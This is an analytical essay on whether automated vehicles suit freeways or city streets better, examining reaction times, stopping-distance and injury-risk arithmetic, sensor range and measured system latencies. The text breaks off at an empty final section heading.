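# Fast reactions and unusual scenes in automated driving: freeways compared with low-speed streets

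## The argument and the claims it rests on

Automated vehicles are cars and trucks in which a computer steers, brakes and accelerates, using cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to detect its surroundings. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. For years they carried passengers only on ordinary streets. Freeways have controlled access, no crossing traffic and normally no pedestrians. Lee (2025), in *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service*, reported that the company began opening them to customers in November 2025.

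About nine years earlier, the engineer Steven Shladover had expected something closer to the reverse. In *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like*, published in Scientific American in 2016, he forecast that the most widespread driverless systems of the next decade would probably be private cars driving themselves on selected stretches of freeway. He thought a computer would struggle with traffic police, crossing guards and left turns across traffic, among other things.

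One argument for favouring freeways is based on reaction speed. When a car is following another at 70 mph and the one ahead brakes hard, the driver behind clearly has to brake, and soon, because at that speed a car covers about 31 metres every second. A car approaching a stop sign on a city street at 10 mph covers only about 4.5 metres a second, so if a police officer is waving traffic through, the driver has time to respond. The hard part is working out that this person is an officer, that the wave is for this car, and that it overrides the sign. If machines are quicker and people are better at making sense of things, a machine should handle the braking car better than a person would, but the stop sign worse.

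In *Self-driving cars*, Housel (2026) bases the argument on evolution. People run at 10 metres per second at most, so human vision developed to track obstacles perhaps 20 or 30 metres ahead. Drivers now use the same eyes at 40 metres per second.

It sounds like a single idea, but it needs four claims, and each of them could fail separately:

1. Machines respond faster than people.
2. A faster response is worth more at high speed.
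3. Freeway hazards are mostly matters of reaction.
4. Scenes needing interpretation occur mostly at low speed.

Measurement can settle whether machines respond faster, and the value of a faster response at speed is mostly a matter of physics. Even if both claims are true, the conclusion that freeways suit machines better could be false, because it also depends on what goes wrong on freeways and on streets, which only crash and incident records can show. "Suits machines better" could mean either that a machine outperforms human drivers by more on freeways than on streets, or that the machine itself has fewer or milder crashes on freeways. Quick reactions support the first reading, but a machine could still have its biggest lead over human drivers on the road where its own mistakes do the most harm.

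### What the terms cover

A comparison of human and machine reaction times has to specify the kind of machine. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set conditions, with no human watching the road. Driver assistance steers or brakes while a human is responsible for watching the road. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), puts the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 of a scale that runs from 0 to 5. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report crashes, a Level 2 car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the human must stay fully engaged. A Level 3 car drives itself in some circumstances, and the human must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no one ready to take over while it stays within its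 limits, and a Level 5 car would have no limits. Waymo's taxis are Level 4.

The scale comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which leaves out automatic emergency braking because it intervenes only for a moment. That is reasonable for a scale of who is driving, but it complicates the comparison between human and automated driving. An ordinary car with emergency braking has some of an automated system's reaction speed and all of a human's judgment, so a test of the argument has to specify whether the human driver's car has emergency braking.

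The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which a developer designed a system. Good performance on dry streets below 45 mph does not show that a system would work on freeways. When a system cannot continue, because a sensor has failed or the car has reached the edge of its domain, it makes a fallback stop, ideally in a safe place, and what counts as safe depends on the road. BSI's *Connected and automated mobility* (2023), a vocabulary from the British standards body, gives the example of a car on a highway that moves to the hard shoulder, slows gently and turns on its hazard lights, while a damaged low-speed shuttle in town might halt at once. If the system can still drive but cannot determine how to proceed, it can request remote assistance from staff elsewhere, who answer its questions or suggest a path.

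Response time is the time from the moment a hazard becomes apparent to the start of braking or steering. On a real road, that first moment can be hard to identify. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) takes up a 2022 proposal by Engström and colleagues to start timing when the first surprising evidence appears that a response is needed. People also respond faster when a conflict escalates faster, a pattern that *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) builds into its model of human drivers. So the reaction-time advantage, the gap between human and machine in the same situation, may shrink in the most urgent cases, where it matters most to the argument. Using a human response time from a slowly developing conflict would overstate the machine's advantage in a sudden one.

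Interpretation means working out what a scene means and which rule applies, as opposed to detecting that an object is there. It gets hard in edge cases, a term people define differently. BSI uses it for a single rare value, such as an extreme of one condition, and calls a rare combination a "corner case". Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, uses a wider definition that suits this subject better. His *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* counts anything under-represented in a system's training data, including new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a scene might contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. If the pole stands in the ground and the person is resting a hand on it, a car should stop, let the person cross if they mean to, and go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should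 stop and wait until the worker turns the sign round. Even if a camera detects all three objects perfectly in both scenes, the car can still do the wrong thing.

### Speed and strangeness vary separately

The braking car is a fast, ordinary scene and the police officer is a slow, strange one, so if a machine did well at the first and badly at the second, it would be unclear whether speed or strangeness made the difference. Varying speed and strangeness independently gives four kinds of scene.

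| | Easy to interpret | Hard to interpret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **High speed** | The car ahead brakes hard at 70 mph | Cones and workers on a freeway contradict the painted lanes |
| **Low speed** | A child runs out from behind a parked car | A police officer waves traffic past a stop sign |

The argument passes over the child and the freeway cones.

A case like the child's happened in January 2026 near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), a child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and a Waymo taxi braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Police said that first responders evaluated the child and reported no injuries. Waymo estimated, using its own computer model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If that is roughly right, a fast reaction reduced the impact speed substantially,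 even on a slow street. A car at 17 mph reaches somebody ten metres ahead in 1.3 seconds. The time available is the distance to the hazard divided by the speed of approach, and on streets many hazards first appear at close range.

Koopman objected, also in Axios, that a careful human would have avoided the panic stop by driving differently amid the chaos of school drop-off, or by taking another route. Koopman pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Waymo's comparison starts both drivers at the same speed in the same place, so it leaves out anything a driver might have done earlier. Faster braking still has value, but a driver may need to use judgment beforehand even in a scene with nothing strange in it.

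The freeway cones are a harder case for the argument, and driverless cars did get into trouble in freeway construction zones in 2026. A car at 70 mph travels about 31 metres every second, which is a reason to value a machine's quick reactions and equally a reason to worry about slow interpretation. Koopman estimates that a remote assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complicated situation. In ten seconds, a car travels over 300 metres at 70 mph but only 45 metres at 10 mph, where it can often stop and wait.

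Motor racing shows the same split at higher speeds. Amaritei, Blackadder and colleagues (2026) report in *(hu)Man vs. Machine* that their student team's driverless car had a delay of 277 milliseconds from sensor to control, against 600 to 700 milliseconds for typical human drivers. They caution that the numbers measure different things, since a person who knows the track has partly planned the response already. Their competition also has a top speed of only about 30 km/h. In the Abu Dhabi league, where cars pass 200 km/h, the best driverless team was 10 seconds slower than the professional driver Daniil Kvyat in 2024 and about 1.5 seconds slower a season later, so driving fast round a known track was improving quickly. But racing at high speed still required the cars to interpret each other, and in 2024 they struggled to do so. Some stopped when a rival came near, and others queued behind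 them, unable to overtake.

### Fitts's list

The idea that people and machines have different strengths is much older than the driverless car. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control that included a list of eleven statements comparing the abilities of people and machines. de Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint the list in full in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, performing repetitive routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and calculating, and doing many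 things at once.

*Sensor Fusion*, a University of Michigan white paper (Schoettle, 2017), applied an adapted version to driving. In it, machines are fast and consistent, while people tire but handle ambiguity well. This is in effect the argument about freeways and streets. Schoettle then calculated stopping distances, assuming a response time of 1.6 seconds for an alert human on a dry road and 0.5 seconds for the machine. The machine's figure came from conversations with people who knew the technology, because published data were lacking.

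Schoettle also assumes that both drivers make the right decision, which removes interpretation from the calculation, and that surprise, which slows people down, should have no effect on a machine's reaction time. The second assumption may hold for an unexpected brake light. It is much less plausible for a scene unlike anything in the training data, where the system may misread what it sees or fail to recognise that it needs to brake. The calculation can show only how much a given head start helps a driver who already knows what to do.

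The Fitts list is now out of date. Fitts half expected this, and the 1951 report warned that nobody could foresee what machines people would build. In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) asked 249 engineering students and 2,948 people recruited online from 103 countries to judge the list's eleven statements. Respondents judged that machines had already overtaken people in detection, perception and long-term memory. The survey measured opinion, not machine performance, but machine perception has improved greatly since then. Schoettle could still cite CAPTCHA puzzles, the distorted images that websites use to tell people from computers, as evidence that machines cope badly with variable images, but that evidence would be weak in 2026.

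A narrower claim about ambiguity survives. Koopman argues that people who meet something new can often sense that it isn't right and slow down while they work it out, whereas machine learning tends to be overconfident in those cases. Koopman also describes today's robotaxis as hybrids of computer and human driver, because remote staff step in when the computer is unsure. Critics of the Fitts list have long complained that it treats people and computers as rivals with fixed strengths, when most real systems combine them. The complaint has some merit here, since the comparison at the stop sign with the police officer may be between a human driver and a remote human worker.

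### Other reasons for thinking freeways easier or harder

Many people think freeways are easier for machines, for reasons unrelated to reaction time. Rahul Jain, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said in LAist's *Waymo is taking on LA freeways. Keep calm and carry on* that surface streets are much harder because they have more variables, such as traffic lights, pedestrians and delivery robots. Lee makes a similar point about freeways, where a car mainly has to hold its lane and keep its distance. That would also be true for a machine with human reflexes, so a good freeway record for driverless cars wouldn't by itself show that quick reactions were the cause. Jain did say that an approaching siren, which requires everyone to pull over, could stump a driverless car, and ambulances use freeways too. In the same article, Jiaqi Ma of UCLA called freeways more predictable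 but added that the car has to deal with emergencies very fast.

The opposite view is that freeways are harder, partly because an error at high speed can do more harm. Around the end of 2017, Stern, in *Why Self-Driving Vehicles Are a Rare Sight on Metro Phoenix Freeways*, suggested that companies were avoiding freeways because one bad mistake at 65 mph could cause a pile-up. Uber's spokesperson replied that surface streets were much more complex. Ashraf Gaffar of Arizona State University told Stern that a backup driver might need five or ten seconds to take over and understand the traffic, far longer than a freeway emergency allows. Lee also sees the human backup as the main issue, because a freeway system is fairly easy to build with a human supervisor but very hard to build without one. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov agrees, and eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless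 Freeway Rides* quotes him calling freeway driving "very easy to learn, but very hard to master" without a human backup. Waymo's timetable is consistent with this, since *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) announced driverless freeway trips for employees over three years after the company launched its driverless taxi service.

Freeway driving is difficult partly because stopping is dangerous. On a quiet street, a car that can't interpret the scene can usually stop where it is and wait for help, though this annoys people. If it stops in a live freeway lane, it becomes a sudden hazard, and the mostly human drivers coming up behind it have to react in time.

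## What a faster response is worth at different speeds

Drivers coming up behind a car that has stopped in a freeway lane need enough road to stop in, and they use up part of it before they touch the brake. Stopping distance is the distance covered during the response time plus the distance covered while braking:

d = v·t + v²/(2μg)

The speed v is in metres per second and the response time t is in seconds, so v·t is how far the car travels before it starts to slow down. The coefficient of friction between tyres and road is μ, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². A car of mass m has kinetic energy ½mv², and under full braking friction slows it with a force of μmg. The car stops when this force times the braking distance equals the kinetic energy. The mass cancels out, which gives the second term, v²/(2μg), as the braking distance. If the speed doubles, the response distance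 doubles but the braking distance quadruples.

The table uses Schoettle's assumed response times of 1.6 seconds for the human and 0.5 seconds for the machine, and a dry road with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.8.

| Speed | Braking distance | Human stops in | Machine stops in | Metres saved | Share saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 mph | 8.0 m | 25.8 m | 13.6 m | 12 m | 48% |
| 45 mph | 25.8 m | 58.0 m | 35.8 m | 22 m | 38% |
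| 70 mph | 62.4 m | 112.5 m | 78.0 m | 34 m | 31% |

The distance saved equals speed multiplied by the reaction-time advantage, assumed here to be 1.1 seconds, so it rises in proportion to speed. It falls as a share of total stopping distance, because braking accounts for more of the total at higher speeds and both drivers brake equally well. Both the distance and the share are proportional to the assumed advantage. If the real difference were half a second, the machine would save only 16 metres at 70 mph.

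A quick response prevents a crash altogether only if the hazard appears beyond the machine's stopping distance but within the human's. At 25 mph that means between 14 and 26 metres ahead, and at 70 mph between 78 and 112 metres. The freeway band is almost three times as long, but the car also travels almost three times as fast, so crossing either band takes 1.1 seconds. Whether quick responses can prevent crashes more often on freeways therefore depends on how far ahead hazards tend to appear, which the formula doesn't include.

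### How hard the slower driver hits

Suppose an obstacle appears exactly at the machine's stopping distance. The machine stops just short of it. The human starts braking 1.1 seconds later, runs out of road, and hits it at a speed of

√(2μg·v·Δt)

where Δt is the reaction-time advantage. The impact can't be faster than v, the original speed. Below about 39 mph the formula gives a number higher than v, which means that the human reaches the obstacle before braking at all. From 70 mph the human hits at about 52 mph, and from 25 mph at the full 25.

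An injury risk curve relates those speeds to the likelihood of injury. Monfort and Mueller (2024) estimated one in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, using 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle struck a pedestrian aged 16 or over. Severe crashes were over-represented in their databases, so they reweighted the sample to match national figures. The risk of death reached 10% at 31 mph, 50% at 42 mph and 90% at 53 mph. For a vehicle and pedestrian with the sample's average characteristics, their formulas give about a 3% risk of death and a 33% risk of serious or fatal injury at 25 mph. At 52 mph, the risk of death is close to 90%. By this measure, the same 1.1 seconds makes a much bigger difference on the freeway.

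On a freeway, though, the curve applies mainly to people who have got out of a broken-down car or are working on the road. Belts, airbags and a crumple zone lower the risk at 52 mph for people inside a car. The comparison also favors the machine by placing the obstacle at the nearest point where the machine can avoid a crash altogether, and other positions give different results.

| Speed | Hazard appears at | Human hits at | Machine hits at |
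| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 mph | 10 m | 25 mph | 17 mph |
| 25 mph | 20 m | 21 mph | stops in time |
| 70 mph | 30 m | 70 mph | 61 mph |
| 70 mph | 60 m | 64 mph | 38 mph |
| 70 mph | 100 m | 31 mph | stops in time |

If a pedestrian appears 30 metres ahead of a car doing 70 mph, the car will almost certainly kill them whether a human or a machine is driving, so a faster response helps very little. At 60 metres it helps a great deal, because the risk of death is a little over a quarter with the machine driving, while a human would still almost certainly kill the pedestrian. On a low-speed street, with a pedestrian 10 metres away, the machine cuts the risk of serious injury from about 33% to 13%. So when a hazard appears very close, quick braking does more good on the slow street than on the freeway.

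The height of the vehicle matters too. Monfort and Mueller found that slowing from 35 mph to 15 mph before impact cut the risk of serious injury from 52% to 9% for a vehicle as tall as the median passenger car in their sample, and from 91% to 11% for one as tall as the median pickup truck.

All of this assumes that the driver brakes in a straight line. Steering around the obstacle is sometimes better, and Lowe and Guvenç (2021), in *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches*, survey systems that do this at highway speeds. The time a car needs to move sideways by its own width depends mostly on grip and much less on forward speed, so at 70 mph a swerve can need less distance than a stop. Reacting sooner also helps with swerving, but only if the driver knows that the next lane is clear.

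### Following another car

The argument's example was a car ahead braking hard, and that car also travels some distance before it stops. In *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies*, Treiber and Kesting derive the gap a follower needs to stop safely even if the leader brakes to a standstill. This gap is the follower's stopping distance minus the leader's braking distance, plus a small margin. If both cars start at the same speed and brake equally hard, the braking distances cancel, leaving the margin and v·t, the distance the follower travels before it starts braking. Ignoring the margin and dividing by speed gives the gap in seconds, which equals the response time. With Schoettle's figures, the human needs a gap of 1.6 seconds and the machine 0.5 seconds, at both 25 and 70 mph.

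People often leave less than that. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) reports an average gap of 1.42 seconds on US highways. It also reports the gap that drivers went below for only 2.5% of their following time, which was 0.44 seconds on highways and 0.80 seconds on local roads. German insurers filmed motorway traffic from drones for UDV's *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* (2024). In the left-hand lane of two-lane sections, 28% of gaps were under one second and more than 60% were under two. Germany's recommended minimum works out to 1.8 seconds.

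A driver who takes 1.6 seconds to react and follows one second behind another car will hit it if it brakes fully to a stop, but the crash is milder than hitting a stationary obstacle. On a dry road the leader loses about 7.8 metres per second of speed in each second of braking, so after 1.6 seconds it is going 28 mph slower than the follower. The difference stops growing once the follower brakes too, so the closing speed at impact never exceeds 28 mph, however fast the cars were going at first. With a one-second gap, the human hits the leader at a closing speed of 28 mph when both cars start at 70 mph, and 23 mph when they start at 25 mph. A machine with the same gap avoids the crash at both speeds. In this example, which makes the argument sound most convincing, a quick response is worth only slightly more on the freeway than at 25 mph.

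The German crash records fit this. Among motorway crashes with injuries, UDV found serious injuries in 16.9% of those that police attributed to following too closely, compared with 26.5% of the rest. Many of the close-following crashes happened in or near traffic jams, where speeds may already have been low, so the arithmetic may not fully explain the difference.

Quick responses do have one added benefit on freeways, because cars there travel in long lines. A driver whose response time is longer than the time gap to the car in front has to brake harder than that car did, and the driver behind then has to respond to the harder braking. Farther back, a driver may need to brake harder than the car can. *A Car-Following Model Relating Reaction Times and Temporal Headways to Accident Frequency* treats the running total of these shortfalls in time as a random process. In that model, adding a fixed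 amount to the average response time multiplies the probability of a collision. An automated car that responds in less time than its gap would offset some of the shortfall, which would protect the cars behind it as well as its own passengers.

A faster response would help only if the automated car didn't use it to follow more closely. In *A Data-Driven Comparison of Car-Following Behaviors of Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles*, Beigi, Li and colleagues fitted a standard traffic model to 59 automated and 59 ordinary vehicles on freeways around Chicago and Washington. The gaps were 1.53 seconds for automated cars and 1.46 seconds for ordinary ones. If those automated cars really respond in half a second, about a second of their gap remains when they do.

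An automated vehicle can't control how closely other drivers follow it, however, so a fast response to the wrong thing is itself a hazard on a busy freeway. If the vehicle brakes hard for something harmless, a driver half a second behind has to avoid a collision. *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026), from Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, describes software that scores how important it is to avoid an unfamiliar object, so that the truck can run over a tumbleweed when it can't change lanes. That score depends on interpreting the object.

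### Seeing far enough

A fast response is no use until the hazard is in view. At 70 mph, a car reaches an object 100 metres away in 3.2 seconds. It needs some of that time to stop and can use the rest to identify the object.

| Hazard detected at | Time to reach it at 70 mph | Machine's time to spare | Human's time to spare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 m | 3.2 s | 0.7 s | none |
| 200 m | 6.4 s | 3.9 s | 2.8 s |
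| 300 m | 9.6 s | 7.1 s | 6.0 s |
| 500 m | 16.0 s | 13.5 s | 12.4 s |
| 1,000 m | 32.0 s | 29.5 s | 28.4 s |

The machine responds 1.1 seconds sooner than the driver, and this advantage is the same at every distance where both can stop. At this speed, seeing 100 metres further gives 3.2 more seconds, so a driver who sees 34 metres further than the machine makes up for the slower response.

Schoettle calculated the highest speed at which human and automated drivers could stop within the distance they could see. On a dry road, the limit was 53 mph for a human at night, who sees about 75 metres by dipped headlights, and 130 mph for an automated car whose radar reaches 250 metres. By day, the limit for a human was 252 mph despite slower reactions, because a human can see a person or object in the road from at least 1,000 metres. Schoettle also worked through a crossroads collision at 40 mph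 in which the human could see the other car earlier than the automated car could. The automated car had about as much time to respond as the human, or less.

At night the ranking reverses. A human driving at 70 mph on dipped headlights, with 75 metres of vision, would hit an unlit obstacle at about 54 mph. With the machine's response time and the same vision, the impact would be at about 15 mph. Seeing farther would help even more, because a driver with ordinary human reflexes who could see 250 metres would stop with more than 130 metres to spare.

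Sensor ranges have grown since Schoettle wrote. Waymo (2020) reported a lidar range of more than 300 metres for its fifth-generation system, and Waymo (2024) reported up to 500 metres, day and night, for the sixth generation's combined sensors. Waymo (2026) described the sixth-generation system as about to begin driverless operation, with radar better suited to rain and snow and lidar that copes better with heavy spray on freeways. Aurora says its current truck lidar reaches more than 450 metres and its next one will reach 1,000, while InsideEVs, a news site, puts the new unit's range at half a mile, or about 800 metres. According to Aurora's *The road never sleeps*, the 450-metre lidar gives a nine-second head start in the dark, and slides from Aurora (2026) list more than 34 seconds of planning time for the 1,000-metre version. These gains come from seeing further and are much larger than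 1.1 seconds.

These are developers' figures for their own products, and detecting an object at 500 metres is easier than identifying it. The sensors also need a clear line of sight. Schoettle's diagrams show how two nearby vehicles, one ahead and one alongside, can hide much of the road. When a truck changes lanes and uncovers a stopped car 90 metres ahead, a lidar range of one kilometre doesn't help, and the outcome depends on how quickly the automated vehicle reacts.

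Where the view is clear, a longer sensor range gives a car more time to interpret the scene. Schoettle calculated how fast a car could go if it had to warn its human driver 10 seconds before an emergency stop became necessary. It could go 47 mph with a range of 250 metres and 84 mph with 500 metres. For a 20-second warning, the limit was 50 mph even with 500 metres. Koopman estimates that a remote assistant may need tens of seconds to respond, which suggests that a car at 70 mph would need a range close to that of the 1,000-metre lidar, and an unobstructed road, to get an answer before it had to brake.

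### Wet roads and heavy trucks

For bad conditions, Schoettle assumed a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.4 and slower responses, 2.5 seconds for the human and 0.75 seconds for the machine. At 25 mph, the machine then stops in 24 metres on a wet road, slightly less than the human needs on a dry one. The machine keeps this advantage up to about 30 mph. At 70 mph, it needs 148 metres on a wet road, while the human needs 112 metres on a dry one.

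A friction coefficient of 0.4 is low for a wet road. Lowe and Guvenç give 0.7 to 0.8 for wet surfaces, 0.2 to 0.5 for loose snow or slush, and as low as 0.05 for ice. Poor grip lengthens braking for both drivers, but the faster one saves the same number of metres if their response times don't change. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, a 1.1-second head start at 70 mph shortens a 549-metre stop by only 34 metres. Slowing down beforehand saves much more distance, and Aurora's trucks do this when dust or fog cuts visibility.

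Heavy trucks have a similar problem because they generally brake less hard than cars. If a loaded truck brakes at 5 m/s², an illustrative figure, a machine driving it at 70 mph needs 114 metres to stop, slightly more than a human needs in a car. Braking distances also no longer cancel when the truck follows a vehicle that brakes harder. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gives a general formula for this case. Behind a car that brakes at 7.8 m/s², the truck needs an extra 0.4 seconds of gap at 25 mph and an extra 1.1 seconds at 70 mph. The extra gap at 70 mph uses up the machine's whole advantage from reacting faster.

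### How much of the claim survives

The argument's second claim, that a faster response is worth more at high speed, holds for one kind of event. When a stationary object comes into view roughly 60 to 110 metres ahead at 70 mph, responding a second sooner can prevent a death or turn near-certain death into probable survival. If the object is closer, too little road is left for the extra second to matter much, and if it is farther away, even a driver who responds later can stop. Few cases on slow streets benefit as much from a faster response. When the car in front brakes hard, higher speed adds little to the value of a quick response, and the main differences on freeways are shorter gaps and longer lines of traffic. The arithmetic also assumes that the 1.1-second figure is correct.

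## Measured response times of people and machines

Schoettle took the human response time of 1.6 seconds in these calculations, and the 2.5 seconds for bad conditions, from a 1986 study of unexpected hazards by Olson and Sivak and from the design guidance of AASHTO, the association of American state highway departments. The machine's 0.5 seconds came only from conversations. Measurements cast doubt on both the 1.6 and the 0.5 seconds. A human's response time also depends heavily on what the driver is responding to.

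### Timing a human driver

Researchers measure drivers' response times in simulators, on test tracks and from video of real near-crashes. An experimenter who controls the car ahead knows exactly when it braked, but a volunteer told to brake at the sight of a brake light is expecting one. Video of ordinary driving captures real surprise, but it is hard to decide when to start timing. A driver following another car toward a red light expects to see brake lights and may already be slowing down, so the moment they come on is a poor point to start from. A car on a side road may be in plain view for several seconds before it becomes clear that it won't give way.

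A much-cited review by Green in 2000 gave 0.7 to 0.75 seconds for a signal the driver expects, 1.25 seconds for a common but unexpected one such as a brake light, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise intrusion. A team at Waymo tried to replace these fixed figures with a formula. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, start the clock at the first surprising evidence, such as brake lights on an open freeway, and then mark the point at which the conflict has become obvious. For a car ahead, that is when its image is growing by 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) per second in the driver's eye. They call the interval between the two points the ramp-up time, and the response time depends on it:

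response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

The driver responds in 0.63 seconds if the danger is obvious at once, and in about 1.6 seconds if the danger takes two seconds to become obvious. These times run until the car begins to slow, so they include moving the foot to the pedal and any delay in the brakes.

The data came from an American study that put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. Engström and colleagues selected 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from it in which the driver was alert and watching the road. The sample is small, two people marked the key moments by hand, and the points scatter widely around the line (correlation 0.55). Engström and colleagues also checked the formula against four simulator experiments in which a vehicle ahead braked unexpectedly, counting only the first event for each driver, when the braking was a real surprise.

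| Drivers | Speed | Gap to vehicle ahead | Its braking | Average response | Formula's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, in cars | 50 mph | 1.3 s | 0.60 g | 1.04 s | 0.94 s |
| 48, in trucks | 50 mph | 1.5 s | 0.35 g | 1.82 s | 2.02 s |
| 20, in cars | 43 mph | 1.5 s | 0.51 g | 2.18 s | 1.87 s |
| 8, in cars | 56 mph | 2.5 s | 0.55 g | 3.16 s | 2.36 s |

A single figure of 1.5 seconds would be nearly half a second too long for the first group and less than half the actual response time of the last. The drivers who took over three seconds had a long gap and the danger grew slowly, so they weren't necessarily sluggish. Engström and colleagues also cite an analysis of many earlier experiments, in which differences in the situation, chiefly the gap to the car ahead, explained 88% of the variation in average response times.

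The usual explanation for response times is that drivers accumulate evidence until they have enough to act on. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that model road users this way. In several comparisons these models did better than models with a fixed delay, but they did not consistently beat other kinds of model, and few researchers had tested their models on new data. In some conflicts drivers deliberately wait before responding. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes a pattern of stimulus, wait and response when a vehicle approaches head-on. Waiting makes sense if the other driver may still steer back, but measuring response time from the first sign of trouble would make these drivers seem slow.

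### What the formula implies for freeways

A distant car's image grows more slowly than a near one's. In the example of two cars one second apart, the distance between them is nearly three times as long at 70 mph as at 25 mph. If the leader brakes fully on a dry road, its image reaches the threshold after about 1.6 seconds at 70 mph and 0.4 seconds at 25 mph, assuming a car 1.8 metres wide. The formula gives a human response time of about 1.4 seconds on the freeway and 0.8 seconds on the street. The driver at 25 mph stops in time, while the one at 70 mph hits the leader at a closing speed of about 24 mph.

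When the human response time was fixed at 1.6 seconds, the human crashed at both speeds, which made a quick response look almost as useful on the street as on the freeway. If human response times vary as the formula predicts, a machine that responds in 0.5 seconds is 0.9 seconds ahead on the freeway but only 0.3 seconds ahead at 25 mph. This supports the argument, although the prediction depends on a line fitted to 36 events.

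A stopped car on a freeway is even harder for people. Engström and colleagues assume that drivers can't see that they are closing on a vehicle until its image grows at 0.005 radians per second. At 70 mph this happens about 106 metres from a stopped car, and braking alone takes 62 metres. By the formula, the driver responds 1.7 seconds later and hits the car at about 28 mph. At 25 mph the driver can see the gap closing from 63 metres away, which leaves plenty of room to stop. Hazard lights or a visible queue would warn the freeway driver earlier. Radar measures closing speed directly, so a machine's advantage here comes mostly from earlier detection rather than quicker reflexes.

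### Distraction and alcohol

All 36 drivers were watching the road. Engström and colleagues examined 60 events in detail and excluded 14 because the driver had looked away. Looking away delays the response by whatever remains of the glance, which can be seconds, whereas a faster computer might shorten the response by tenths of a second. At 70 mph a car covers 63 metres during a two-second glance. Alcohol and fatigue can slow even a driver who is watching the road, in this framework by slowing the build-up of evidence. The formula can't be used to estimate the size of this effect, because Engström and colleagues excluded impaired drivers.

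Lowe and Guvenç cite a federal survey of American crashes from 2005 to 2007, in which failures to recognise a hazard, including distraction, made up 41% of drivers' critical errors. Bad decisions, such as driving too fast for the conditions, made up another 33%. A machine that monitored the road continuously could prevent many recognition failures even if it responded no faster than an attentive person.

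### Where a machine's time goes

An automated driving system also needs time to respond. It has to wait for the next sensor frame, find and track objects, predict their movement, plan a response, and then apply the brakes. A lidar that scans ten times a second can take up to 100 milliseconds to record an event.

He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, timed the computing stages on a full-size vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system.

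| Stage | Mean | Slowest 1% take at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing sensor data | 91 ms | 158 ms |
| Working out the car's own position | 31 ms | 91 ms |
| Detecting and tracking objects | 281 ms | 521 ms |
| Planning | 119 ms | 267 ms |
| Whole chain | 522 ms | 1,037 ms |

Passing data between programs took about 369 of the 522 milliseconds. He and Shi project that a faster method would cut the total to 290 milliseconds. One response in a hundred takes over a second, and such a delay can coincide with an emergency.

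These times leave out the delays of the sensor and the brakes. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) estimates that steering takes about 270 milliseconds from command to movement, based on subtracting the other delays in a remote-driving test. Brakes may be quicker or slower, but if they take about as long, the Autoware vehicle would respond in 0.8 to 0.9 seconds. That is slower than the 0.63 seconds the formula gives for a person facing an instantly obvious danger. Commercial systems may be much faster, as the student racing car described earlier was.

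Newer driving models can be slower than older ones. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) timed publicly available research models on one type of graphics processor. Older designs produced a plan in 63 to 85 milliseconds. Newer models that combine vision with language, or that predict how a scene will develop, took 0.49 to 4.1 seconds. The newer models generally scored higher on a driving benchmark, so a developer who wants better judgment may have to accept slower responses.

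The delays were longer on a real car. An older model took 0.81 seconds to go from camera image to finished plan, and the top-scoring model took 1.50 seconds. The older model completed all five trips on a 143-metre route at up to 9 mph, while the top-scoring model completed none. In 1.5 seconds, a car travels 6 metres at 9 mph and 47 metres at 70 mph.

How much delay a car can tolerate depends partly on how it uses a late plan. The older model still finished every trip when Huang and colleagues delayed its plans by an extra second, because the car kept steering along the planned path using its current position. In their simulations, a different model that had to repeat its last command until a new one arrived crashed on 80 to 90% of routes. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar sharp drop in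 performance in simulation. The cars completed at least 92% of routes with up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, but at most 8% with 200 milliseconds.

One remedy is to split the work between a slow model and a fast path. In the system described in *SWIFT* (2026), the slow model takes 942 milliseconds to update its picture of the surroundings, while the fast path uses the latest stored picture and fresh camera images to act in 110 milliseconds. This is promising for reacting to a braking car ahead. If a strange scene appears between updates, presumably only the fast path interprets it until the slow model has processed it.

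### Cruise control and deliberate caution

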